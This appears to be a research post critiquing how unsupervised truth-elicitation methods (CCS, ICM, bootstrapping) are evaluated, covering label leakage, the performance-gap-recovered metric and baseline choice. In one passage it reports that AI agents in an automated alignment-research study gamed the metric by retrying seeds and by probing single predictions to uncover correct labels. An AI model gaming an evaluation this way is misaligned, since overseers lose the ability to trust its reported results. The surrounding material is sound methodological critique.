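Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on unmodified GSM8K, which could favour CCS over random probes as well as PCA. This choice could also lower the supervised ceiling and make CCS look closer to it. All the probes may gain an advantage over prompting, which has no layer to choose. The unmodified dataset had one correct and one incorrect solution for each question, so even the probes trained on only correct solutions benefited from a layer chosen with balanced labels.

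A simple alternative is to fix a middle layer before looking at any results. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trained four kinds of supervised probe to classify statements as true or false, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers for all its models and datasets. Choosing a layer on this basis relies on labels from earlier tasks but needs none from the new one. The researcher should still report results for the other layers, since a result that holds only at layer 16 is less convincing than one that holds from layer 12 to layer 20.

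### Prompts and training runs

Burns and colleagues usually averaged results over about nine prompts per dataset, which needs no labels. But when they tested how little data CCS needs, they trained it on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, and picking that prompt requires labels. Their finding that CCS can sometimes do well with a single contrast pair therefore depends on labels. Choosing prompts at random and averaging the results would show what a user without labels could expect.

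The choice of prompt can affect CCS much more than it affects a supervised probe. Mallen and colleagues replaced their single question format with a mixture of at least ten formats and tested Mistral 7B on hard questions in contexts where it answers falsely. The scores they report work out to an AUROC of about 0.82 for CCS with the single format and 0.56 with the mixture. Logistic regression on the same kind of contrast pairs fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. CCS recovered to about 0.76 when they ended every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct, a change that needs no labels.

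The random starting point matters too. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on nine datasets from 30 random starting points and found that it did not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. Keeping only the most accurate run would hide these failures. Burns and colleagues instead chose runs by their loss. They also fixed the training length at 1,000 passes through the data and chose a learning rate that consistently gave a low loss.

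Internal coherence maximization has a setting that balances how well the labels predict one another against how often they contradict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* sometimes lowered this setting when the search was too slow, which is a fair way to tune an unsupervised method because it uses no validation data. Stopping at the most accurate checkpoint would be unfair because finding it requires labels. This matters especially for methods whose accuracy can collapse during training, as Shrivastava and colleagues found with some of theirs.

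### Leaving out datasets where the probe fails

Fabien Roger's random-probe experiments included only datasets on which a supervised probe reached 90% accuracy. A user can't apply this filter to unlabeled questions.

Suppose CCS gets 90% on four datasets that pass the filter and 60% on six that don't. Its average accuracy is 90% with the filter and 72% without it. Both figures are useful, because the first describes CCS under good conditions and the second describes what to expect on a new dataset.

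### Counting the labels

One way to measure the help from labels is to count the options they are used to choose among. Choosing one of two signs for a probe takes one bit of information, and choosing one of 32 layers takes five, because 2⁵ = 32. Choosing among nine prompts adds 3.2 bits and choosing among ten training runs adds 3.3, for a total of about 12.5. That is far less than the 600 bits in the labels of a balanced training set of 600 questions.

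Even a few bits of label information can inflate a score if they come from the test set. On 400 test questions, choosing the better sign raises the expected accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 52%. Also choosing the best of 32 layers raises it to about 56% if the layers' errors are independent. Layers in a real model tend to make similar errors, so the inflation would be smaller.

But counting bits understates how many labels the choice requires. Suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 80% and another has 82%. If their errors are independent, it takes about 3,000 labelled questions for the difference to be twice its standard error. The researcher uses these labels only to choose between two layers, but could have trained a supervised probe on all of them. A fair comparison should therefore count every label the researcher looked at while making decisions, including those used to balance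 the data.

### A supervised probe with the same labels

If a researcher uses 20 labelled questions to set up CCS, a fair baseline is a supervised probe trained on those 20 questions. The probe's training should also use the unlabelled questions, since CCS uses them. For example, the researcher could use PCA to find the ten directions along which the unlabelled contrast differences vary most, and then use the labels to find the best combination of those ten.

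This can make a large difference. In the earlier example with two round clouds in 1,024 dimensions, a supervised probe with 20 labels got 70%. If the clouds filled only ten dimensions, the same 20 labels would give about 97%. Real activations may not be this simple, and the truth direction may lie outside the top ten dimensions. Still, a weak result from ordinary logistic regression on 20 questions wouldn't show that 20 labels are useless. Few-shot prompting with the same labelled questions is another baseline worth testing.

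In the closest published comparison for CCS, by Mallen and colleagues, a supervised probe (logistic regression on contrast pairs) could learn from up to 4,000 labels, whereas CCS and PCA used labels only to choose the sign and layer. After training on Alice's easy questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, while CCS and PCA both reached about 0.71. This shows that labels on easy questions are valuable when there are plenty of them, but it doesn't show how CCS compares with a probe trained on 20 or 100 labels.

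Mallen and colleagues also let CCS and PCA train on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. The AUROC fell to about 0.58 for CCS and 0.65 for PCA, even though golden labels determined the sign. Using such questions without labels should be the main advantage of an unsupervised method, so they conclude that these methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. The methods' advantage is that they rarely follow the model's false answers, and a supervised method might be able to do the same.

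Internal coherence maximization outperformed training on 512 human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* used it to train reward models, which score an assistant's responses, on 5,000 unlabelled pairs of responses. On RewardBench, a test for such models, they beat reward models trained on the 512 labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When both approaches had 5,000 pairs, the unsupervised one was slightly ahead with Haiku but behind with Sonnet.

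Much of Sonnet's 6% advantage seems to come from more data. The unsupervised Sonnet model scored 0.79 with 5,000 pairs and 0.74 with 512. The model trained on 512 human labels must have scored about 0.73 to 0.75, so the two were roughly equal with the same number of pairs. With Haiku, the unsupervised model was still ahead at 512 pairs. A stronger baseline would be a model trained on the 512 human labels, used to label the remaining pairs, and then trained again on all 5,000.

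## Reporting results as a fraction of the gap to the ceiling

CCS is 78.5% accurate on DeBERTa and 71.5% accurate on T5, so it seems to work better on DeBERTa. But calibrated zero-shot prompting already gets 76.3% on DeBERTa and only 58.8% on T5, while the supervised ceilings are 86.1% and 84.6%. CCS therefore covers 22% of the distance from prompting to the ceiling on DeBERTa, and 49% on T5. This share is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

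PGR = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 when a method only matches the floor, 1 when it matches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than the floor. PGR depends heavily on the choice of floor. The same average accuracy for CCS gives a PGR of 63% with one floor and 8% with another.

### From weak supervisors to untruthful answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) to study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who supervise a system that knows more than they do. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on golden labels and used its predictions to label new questions. They then fine-tuned one copy of a large model on these imperfect labels and another copy on golden labels. The small model's accuracy is the floor,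 and the large model's accuracy after training on golden labels is the ceiling. If these are 60% and 90%, and the large model gets 75% after training on the imperfect labels, its PGR is 15/30, or 50%. Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT, large models usually recovered only about 10%.

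This floor doesn't account for what the large model could do without extra training. On chess puzzles, some large models that had learned from much weaker ones did worse than models of the same size with zero-shot prompting. A model can therefore have a positive PGR even if the training made it worse. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) avoids this problem by using the zero-shot model as the floor. It scores a model fine-tuned on easy questions, uses a model fine-tuned on hard questions as the ceiling, and tests all three models on hard questions. Easy training data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap.

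Mallen and colleagues used another floor for their models that answer falsely when the prompt names "Bob". This floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and its AUROC against the truth averaged 0.53 on hard questions. The ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in the truthful "Alice" prompts, and it averaged 0.87. CCS recovered 54% of that gap after training on Alice's easy questions, and the best supervised probe recovered 75%.

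A floor based on false answers can be far below chance. On the squaring task it was 0.26, with a ceiling of 0.82. A probe that guessed at random, with an AUROC of 0.50, would recover

(0.50 − 0.26) / (0.82 − 0.26) = 43%

of the gap. This makes sense as a measure of how much less misleading a probe is than Bob's answers, but it would be a mistake to read the 43% as knowledge. CCS recovered 68% on this task, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. Measured from chance, that is only 44% of the way to the ceiling.

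### One accuracy, six percentages

In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, CCS averaged 71.2% over five models, and the supervised ceiling averaged 83.7%. With these two averages fixed, the percentage in the last column depends only on the floor.

| Floor | Floor accuracy | CCS minus floor | Ceiling minus floor | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score divided by ceiling) | 0 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 85% |
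| Chance | 50.0 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 63% |
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 8.4 | 20.9 | 40% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 4.0 | 16.5 | 24% |
| PCA, version 1 | 69.2 | 2.0 | 14.5 | 14% |
| PCA, version 2 | 70.1 | 1.1 | 13.6 | 8% |

CCS is 12.5 points below the ceiling in every row, but those points make up 37% of the gap from chance and 92% of the gap from PCA. The early results therefore came to look weaker as people compared them with stronger baselines, even though the accuracy of CCS stayed at 71.2%. CCS closes 63% of the gap from chance, so it finds a good deal of what a supervised probe can find. It closes only 8% of the gap from PCA, which means its training objective adds little to PCA.

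An even stricter floor is each model's best score among calibrated prompting, PCA and the bimodal search. CCS beats that floor by only 0.3 points on average, which is 3% of the gap to the ceiling. This comparison is slightly unfair to CCS, because picking the best baseline requires labels.

The table has no row for random probes because nobody has published their accuracy for these five models and ten datasets. Using the 75% average from Fabien Roger's experiments as the floor would give CCS a PGR of −44%, but that average comes from easier datasets, and the floor, score and ceiling all have to be measured on the same questions.

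Dividing the score by the ceiling without subtracting a floor makes results look better than they are. *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat this way, dividing each probe's accuracy on a dataset by that of the best probe trained directly on the same dataset and capping the result at 100%. Of the probes on middle and later layers, 36% scored above 80% on this measure.

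A commenter asked whether a random probe would score 100%. The author replied that it would probably do poorly, because the best probe on each dataset sets the standard. Who is right depends on how accurate the best probe is. Guessing between two answers gets about half of the best probe's accuracy when that probe gets 99%, but 83% of it when the probe gets 60%, which passes the 80% mark. With the average ceiling in the CCS experiments, guessing would recover 60% of the ceiling accuracy.

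### Why narrow gaps give unstable ratios

T0's floor (its calibrated zero-shot accuracy) and its supervised ceiling are both 90.5%, so the denominator is zero and PGR is undefined. CCS gets 77.6%, 12.9 points lower. Its PGR would be −129 (or −12,900%) if the ceiling were 90.6%, but +129 if the ceiling were 90.4%, because the numerator and denominator would then both be negative. Most test sets have 400 questions, so a 0.1-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

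Other floors give ordinary numbers for T0. CCS recovers 68% of the gap to the ceiling measured from chance and 49% measured from PCA in version 2. The second figure is high mainly because PCA scored only 65.3% on T0.

Averages of PGR are also tricky. With calibrated prompting as the floor, the other five models have very different ratios.

| Model | CCS minus floor | Ceiling minus floor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
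| RoBERTa | −2.2 | 15.5 | −14% |
| DeBERTa | 2.2 | 9.8 | 22% |
| GPT-J | 5.7 | 22.1 | 26% |
| T5 | 12.7 | 25.8 | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 1.7 | 9.4 | 18% |

The mean of these ratios is about 20%, while dividing the average improvement by the average gap gives 24%. The second calculation gives more weight to models with wide gaps, and T5 has both the widest gap and the highest PGR. Without T5, both calculations give 13%. Dividing the averages also makes it possible to include T0. This lowers the result from 24% to about 9%, because T0 reduces the average improvement and adds nothing to the total gap.

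The difference between the two calculations is much larger in the results of Mallen and colleagues. On their capitals dataset, a probe trained on Bob's false answers has an AUROC of 0.89 against the truth, because Bob says "yes" to the largest city in each region, which is often the capital. The ceiling is 0.93. CCS gets a PGR of −6.68, which looks far worse than the AUROC of roughly 0.6 it corresponds to. On the authors dataset, the floor and the ceiling both round to 0.64, and the PGR of CCS is −14.59. The rounded figures don't show which is higher. If the ceiling were slightly below the floor, a negative PGR would mean that CCS had beaten the floor.

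Averaging the PGRs of CCS over the 11 datasets would give −146%, but leaving out two of them, capitals and authors, would change this to +58%. Mallen and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the AUROCs first and then calculating one ratio, which gives the 54% reported above. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead takes the median across its language tasks, so a few extreme ratios have little effect.

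### How sampling error grows

The instability comes from dividing by a small number that is itself uncertain. If the errors in the three scores are independent, the standard error of PGR is approximately

√[σ²(score) + PGR² σ²(ceiling) + (1 − PGR)² σ²(floor)] / gap

where each σ is the standard error of one score. An accuracy of 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 points. Suppose all three scores have an error of this size and the PGR is 50%. The square root is then about 2.4 points whatever the gap is.

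| Gap between floor and ceiling | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 8 percentage points |
| 15 points | 16 percentage points |
| 10 points | 24 percentage points |
| 5 points | 49 percentage points |

With a gap of 2 points, the approximation is useless because sampling error would put the measured floor above the measured ceiling about a quarter of the time.

The three errors are not independent, because all three methods answer the same test questions. An unusually easy test set raises every score, and some of the error cancels out. To account for this, the researcher can use bootstrapping, which means drawing a new test set of the same size from the original questions, allowing repeats, and recalculating all three scores and the ratio. Doing this a few thousand times gives an interval for PGR. If some of the resampled gaps are close to zero or negative, the interval will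 be very wide, and the ratio probably isn't worth reporting.

Resampling questions doesn't show how much the result would change on other models. If we treat the five models as a sample, the standard error is about 12 percentage points for the 24% and about 9 for the 8%. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

### When people optimize the ratio

PGR is also easy to inflate with labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested stopping each training run at the point where its accuracy on golden labels was highest. On the language tasks, this added 15 percentage points to PGR compared with the end of training, and 10 compared with stopping according to the weak model's labels. The paper doesn't count this as a valid method. A gain of 10 points in PGR may be only a point or two of accuracy, so a small leak of label information can look like substantial progress.

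In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The team chose a pair of models with a substantial performance gap. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used CCS to decide which of the weak model's labels to trust. It picked the layer with the lowest CCS loss and set the probe's sign by agreement with the weak labels, so neither choice required golden labels. But the method also included several other techniques, such as a search for model weights that gave consistent answers when the two responses swapped places, so we can't tell from the 0.93 how much CCS contributed.

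A high PGR is more convincing on a dataset that wasn't used to develop the method. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Some also changed their prediction on a single question and checked whether PGR went up, which revealed the correct label. The researchers disqualified entries when they caught agents gaming the task. On maths and coding datasets that the agents had not used for development, the best method recovered 0.94 and 0.47 of the gap, respectively. But when the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only half a point, which was within the noise.

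### Floors computed from the text alone

A probe may score well on a set of statements because the true and false ones contain different words. Chance, prompting and PCA baselines don't account for this. Garg measures it with a floor that doesn't use a language model.

Garg's formula has the same form as PGR:

U = (R − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

R is the probe's score, the floor is the best score achievable from chosen simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. Garg calls the gap between the floor and the ceiling the headroom. The score is R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, for numerical targets and accuracy for true-or-false labels.

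One of Garg's experiments shows why such a ratio is useful. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies, then probed them for the total precision of those studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about the answer. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it. Without the ratio, the drop in R² could have been mistaken for a worsening of the models' internal representation. Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly because the data came from a known formula. An exact calculation isn't possible for ordinary questions.

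For published truth probes, the simple inputs are counts of short sequences of words and characters in each statement. Garg used labels to train ordinary classifiers on these counts, then tested them on new statements. The classifiers were close to chance on most of the datasets, but reached 0.99 and 0.97 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A classifier can learn, for example, that a statement containing "larger than ninety" is usually false. A probe trained and tested on such statements can score only slightly higher than these classifiers, so its score is little evidence that the model represents truth.

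Testing on another subject removes this shortcut. Garg trained the text classifier on both sets of number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, where it got 0.49. Published probes with the same training and test sets got 0.97, so with a ceiling of 1,

U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94%

Those probes used labels, so this is evidence that the model has a direction for truth that works across subjects, not that CCS can find it.

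The text classifier uses labels, as the supervised ceiling does, so it is most relevant to that ceiling. If it scores nearly as high, the ceiling may partly reflect wording. CCS has no labels to teach it that "larger than ninety" usually goes with "false". Running PCA on word counts from the contrast pairs would be a closer comparison for CCS. When the two halves of each pair differ only in the final answer word, the difference in their word counts is the same for every question, so subtracting the mean leaves nothing and PCA scores at chance. CCS can still follow a feature of the wording that the language model has combined with the answer, such as question length, and a text floor doesn't rule that out.

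The true ceiling for these datasets is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. An estimated ceiling that is too low would make U too high. A better text classifier could raise the floor, which would also lower U. Garg therefore treats U values as approximate and compares the raw scores when the headroom is small.

The ratio also misleads when the text floor is far below chance. A classifier trained only on "larger than" statements gets 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, because the relationship it learned is reversed. A published probe gets 0.55 on the same test. Under the formula, the probe would have recovered 55% of the headroom, although it barely beats guessing. Garg doesn't normalize such results. Mallen and colleagues use floors below chance, but they chose theirs to measure the distance from a particular set of false answers.

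The choice of simple inputs for the floor matters as much as the choice of baseline did for CCS. Garg also used probes to predict the colour of the disc on each square from a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe with 74% accuracy recovered 33% of the headroom when the floor's only inputs were the move number and the square. The same probe recovered −30% when those inputs also included which player had placed each disc.

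### What to report

A report should start with the raw scores, because readers can calculate any ratio from them but can't recover them from a ratio. It should give the method's accuracy or AUROC, and the same measure for the supervised ceiling and every floor (chance, prompting, random probes, PCA and, where wording could reveal the answer, a text classifier). Each score needs an interval, with a note of whether it covers the choice of questions, models or both. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several floors when there is no obvious choice.

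PGR is worth reporting when the gap is wide compared with its own uncertainty. A reasonable minimum is five times the gap's standard error, because an error of one standard error in the gap then changes the ratio by about a fifth. On a single 400-question test where the floor and ceiling have independent standard errors of 2 points each, the gap should be at least 14 points. Reports should name the floor used for each percentage and calculate any average over datasets from the average scores, not by averaging the ratios. For T0, with calibrated prompting as the floor, a report should give the accuracies without PGR.

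## The same comparisons applied to internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) came much closer to its supervised ceiling than CCS did. CCS recovered 24% of the gap between calibrated prompting and a supervised probe, while ICM recovered 96% and 97% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and golden fine-tuning on two datasets. But zero-shot prompting is an easy baseline to beat. When other researchers labelled the same data with simpler methods that also used no golden labels, they closed nearly as much of the gap.

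### How the search works

ICM uses a pretrained model to label a set of examples and searches for labels that fit together. Each example is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a maths problem, and its label is "True" or "False". The researcher then fine-tunes the model on the labels or puts them in a prompt, rather than training a probe.

To score a set of labels, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and reads off the probability of the hidden label. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* calls the total "mutual predictability":

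P = sum of log P(label | its example, all other labelled examples)

If four labels get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, P is −0.66. If each label gets 0.6, P is −2.04. The hope is that labels following a single concept the model has learned will be easier to predict than arbitrary ones.

Marking everything "True" is also very predictable, so ICM penalizes contradictions. Two solutions to the same problem can't both be true if their final answers differ, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The full score is

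U = αP − I

where I counts contradictions and α starts at 50. In the published formula, each contradictory pair counts twice and so costs 2 points. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.94 is enough to outweigh that. It isn't surprising, then, that maximizing U still left many contradictions, and the ICM team added a separate step to repair them.

The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. With no initial examples, the model has too little context to infer the task, while starting with random labels for every example often traps the search in a poor solution. ICM then picks another example and gives it the label to which the model assigns a higher probability. If that label contradicts another example's label, ICM tries the consistent combinations of labels for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest U.

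ICM accepts a change that increases U. If the change lowers U by Δ, ICM accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.1 after 2,560 steps. Suppose a new label has a probability of 0.9 and doesn't affect how predictable the other labels are. Adding it lowers U by 5.3, so ICM accepts it 59% of the time at the start and 1% of the time after 2,560 steps. If the label's probability were 0.6 instead, ICM would accept it 8% of the time at the start. The search therefore favours examples on which the model is confident.

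ICM can also change labels it has already assigned. This seems to work, because accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

### Results against golden and human labels

The ICM team used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other datasets. The three main datasets each had 2,048 to 2,560 training examples. The last four columns give the test accuracy of a Llama model trained on each set of labels. Each GPT-4o label is the majority vote of ten GPT-4o answers.

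| Dataset | Zero-shot | CCS | GPT-4o labels | Human labels | ICM labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 67.0 | 75.1 | – | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 81.9 | – | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 68.0 | – |
| Author gender | 65 | – | 77.0 | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

ICM beats CCS by 10 points on GSM8K, 28 on TruthfulQA and 15 on Alpaca. The comparison isn't quite fair, since ICM's labels go into fine-tuning and CCS leaves the model unchanged. On GSM8K, golden labels work about 10 points better in fine-tuning than in a prompt, so fine-tuning could explain ICM's whole lead there. Fine-tuning on CCS's labels would make the comparison fairer, but I doubt it would close the 28-point gap on TruthfulQA.

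On Alpaca, ICM beat human labels by 2.5 points. This lead is modest, since the test set has 933 questions and each accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

Author gender was meant to be a task on which models are much better than people. Five annotators labelled 48 pairs of blog posts for use in the prompt, with an accuracy of 53.8%, which is close to random. Prompting with their labels did much worse than ICM, but with a better prompt format, even zero-shot prompting gets about 75%. So the result is good evidence that people can't supply useful labels for this task, and weaker evidence that ICM's search is a good way to replace them.

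The ICM team also tried the method on data used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 examples from a set of nearly 400,000, and a reward model trained on those examples labelled the rest. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model, as judged by a third reward model. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, won 92% against the human-supervised assistant.

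ICM can't draw out an ability that the model doesn't have, and later experiments with Claude 4 Sonnet showed this limit. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most reward models were close to chance, but one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

### Poems about the sun

ICM also can't find a concept that the model has no reason to connect with the task. To show this, the ICM team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

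This is expected, because nothing in the task description or the unlabelled poems reveals the preference. The result is still a useful check on the experiment, since ICM should have done better than chance here too if golden labels had leaked into the search.

The failure would be hard to notice without ground-truth labels, because ICM always returns some set of labels and poems can be sorted coherently in many ways that have nothing to do with the sun. A commenter on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* who tried to replicate ICM ran it on a set of moral dilemmas without knowing what it would find. When asked to explain its labels, the model described a split between restraint and assertiveness. The commenter compared this to PCA, which also finds a major source of variation whether or not anyone wanted it.

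### Simpler ways to label the data

To find out which parts of ICM mattered, Shrivastava and colleagues removed the search for mutually predictable labels and used the remaining parts to build several procedures that need less compute.

The simplest baseline is few-shot prompting with random labels, which recovered 53% to 93% of the gap to prompting with many golden labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within 1 point of few-shot prompting with golden labels, so it hardly mattered whether the labels were correct. On GSM8K, random labels levelled off at about 61%, while golden labels reached about 68%.

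Bootstrapping tries to close the remaining gap by using the model's own predictions as labels. The researcher

1. gets zero-shot predictions for a random subset of the training examples,
2. puts eight of these in a prompt, half "True" and half "False", and uses it to label another subset,
3. puts 128 of the new predictions in the prompt for the test questions.

On the author-gender task, where random labels did worse than zero-shot prompting, one round of bootstrapping matched golden few-shot prompting. On GSM8K, it took at least two rounds to improve results much. Keeping only the most confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after more rounds.

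Consistent bootstrapping also removes contradictions between rounds. On Alpaca, it compares the claims "A is better" and "B is better", marks the higher-scoring one "True", and marks the other "False". On GSM8K, it finds the highest-scoring solution to each problem. If that score is above zero, it marks this solution and any others with the same final answer "True" and the rest "False". This procedure recovered 83% to 100% of the gap to many-shot prompting with golden labels.

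The same procedures can supply labels for fine-tuning. Shrivastava and colleagues labelled 512 examples, fine-tuned the model on them, used the updated model to label the next 512, and repeated this for three passes through the data. Consistent bootstrapping recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and golden fine-tuning, while labels predicted from random-label prompts recovered 62% to 96%.

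On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with the contradictions removed was almost enough. Removing contradictions can help this much because comparing two answers is easier than judging one. Suppose the model's scores for right and wrong solutions form two overlapping bell curves, and the best threshold classifies 68% of solutions correctly. If each problem has one right and one wrong solution, picking the one with the higher score is correct about 75% of the time, even though the model hasn't learned anything new.

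The ICM team's own method for large datasets looks a lot like consistent bootstrapping. It splits the data into several parts and relabels each part using a model trained on the labels of the others. In each group of related claims, the most confident prediction then determines the other labels. The method has no step for accepting or rejecting individual changes, so it omits most of the original search.

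Closing the gap to the ceiling on these datasets is an easy test, at least with a few thousand training examples. ICM passes it, but so do methods without its search, and they score so close to the ceiling that ICM has little room to do better. These comparisons can't establish which method is better, because the published ICM scores come from a different prompt format, with a stray space that may have lowered them.

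### Correct labels inside the consistency rule

The TruthfulQA results have a more serious problem. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues say the consistency rule for TruthfulQA forbids two different answers to the same question from both being correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually used the golden labels, requiring answers with the same golden label to get the same predicted label and answers with opposite golden labels to get opposite ones.

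Five answers to a question can be labelled in 2⁵ = 32 ways, but the rule allows only two of them, the correct labelling and its exact reverse. Suppose the model is right about each answer 70% of the time, with independent errors. If it chose between the two labellings by a majority vote over the five answers, it would label all five correctly 84% of the time.

Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which all have the same golden label. If the model identifies London as wrong, the rule makes the other three wrong too. The four answers also contradict one another, so even a model that has no information about the cities would assign a low probability to all four being "True".

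The ICM team worried about leaks because their results seemed too good to be true. They repeated the experiments on different datasets, copied the data to a new file without the labels, and had a team member replicate the findings with separate code. Copying the data wouldn't have caught this problem if the new file still recorded which answers belonged together.

The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result. When the ICM team removed logical consistency altogether, TruthfulQA results were only moderately worse. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same leaky rule for comparison, but fine-tuning on consistent zero-shot predictions still fell short of golden fine-tuning on TruthfulQA. Still, the 90.9% should not count as a fully unsupervised score. The rules for GSM8K, Alpaca and author gender don't have this flaw, because anyone can apply them without knowing which answer is right.

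### Reproducing the results and paying for them

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to run ICM with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%. They confirmed with the ICM team that they had used the same settings as the ICM paper, and other researchers told them about similar problems.

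Stopping the Alpaca run at 75% would have required golden labels, but the user might be able to detect the drop in accuracy from ICM's own score, U. If U fell when accuracy did, the user could keep the labels from before the fall. If U kept rising while accuracy collapsed, more coherent labels would be less accurate, which would be a much more serious problem for the method. This would be easy to check by plotting U alongside accuracy for these runs.

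ICM also needs a lot of compute. Each time it tries a new label, it recalculates the probability of every label already in the set, which takes one forward pass (one run of the model on an input) per label. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least about n²/2 passes, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Splitting the data into batches would reduce this, but ICM would no longer require labels in different batches to predict one another.

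An early version of the ICM paper made the method seem to need much less compute. It reported an average of 2.0 to 3.9 forward passes per example, measured on 128 examples. A later version gives the same numbers but calls them iterations. With an average of 64 labels in the set, that many iterations would take about 130 to 250 passes per example.

Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples using internal coherence maximization with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H200 processors. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the difference would be larger on a bigger dataset.

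### Does coherence matter apart from accuracy?

The simpler methods don't explain away all of the evidence in ICM's favour. The ICM team added random errors to golden labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Prompting with ICM's labels still gave much better results, so it seems to matter which labels are wrong as well as how many.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) looks at this more closely. Feng also worked on the original ICM paper. The experiments use ICM to predict how particular groups, such as the citizens of a country or the supporters of a political party, would answer survey questions. The golden label is the group's most common answer, so the experiments test whether a model can reproduce opinions rather than identify truths.

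With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, prompts with ICM labels scored 71.7% on a survey covering many countries and 81.9% on an American one. Prompts with golden labels scored 71.2% and 81.0%. Mahbub and colleagues then scrambled the ICM labels while keeping their overall accuracy within half a percentage point. Scores fell by about 8 points on both surveys, reaching the zero-shot level on the international one.

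The results were less consistent on other models. On the international survey, ICM labels recovered roughly half to two-thirds of the gain from golden labels for the five smaller models. For the smallest, OLMo-3-7B, ICM labels did worse than zero-shot prompting on three of the four datasets.

These experiments are good evidence that coherent labels work better than scrambled ones. They don't show that ICM's search is the best way to find coherent labels, because Mahbub and colleagues didn't include bootstrapping or random-label prompting among their baselines. Bootstrapped labels also come from the model's own predictions, so they should be fairly coherent too. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that bootstrapping often increases mutual predictability without optimizing for it.

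*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests a reason. It defines coherence by predicting each label only from the ones before it, whereas ICM uses all the others. If two labels always match but are equally likely to be "True" or "False", both are perfectly predictable under ICM's measure, but only the second is predictable under the sequential measure. In a large set of weakly related examples, this difference should matter less, because the first few dozen labels provide most of the useful context. If so, labelling new examples from a prompt of earlier predictions, as bootstrapping does, should get most of the benefit of ICM's search.

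A commenter on the original post tested a probe-based version of ICM. It searched for labels that a probe could predict from one another, and it recovered nearly 100% of the gap to the supervised ceiling on several datasets. In follow-up work, CCS did about as well, and the commenter became "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

A direct test would compare ICM labels with bootstrapped labels in the same prompt format, on a dataset where bootstrapping falls well short of golden labels. Canavan and colleagues built harder datasets, but they ran bootstrapping instead of ICM because bootstrapped labels were about as accurate and took much less compute to produce. Their results therefore apply to ICM only to the extent that the two methods fail in the same way.

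## Repeating the comparisons where truth is not the most prominent feature

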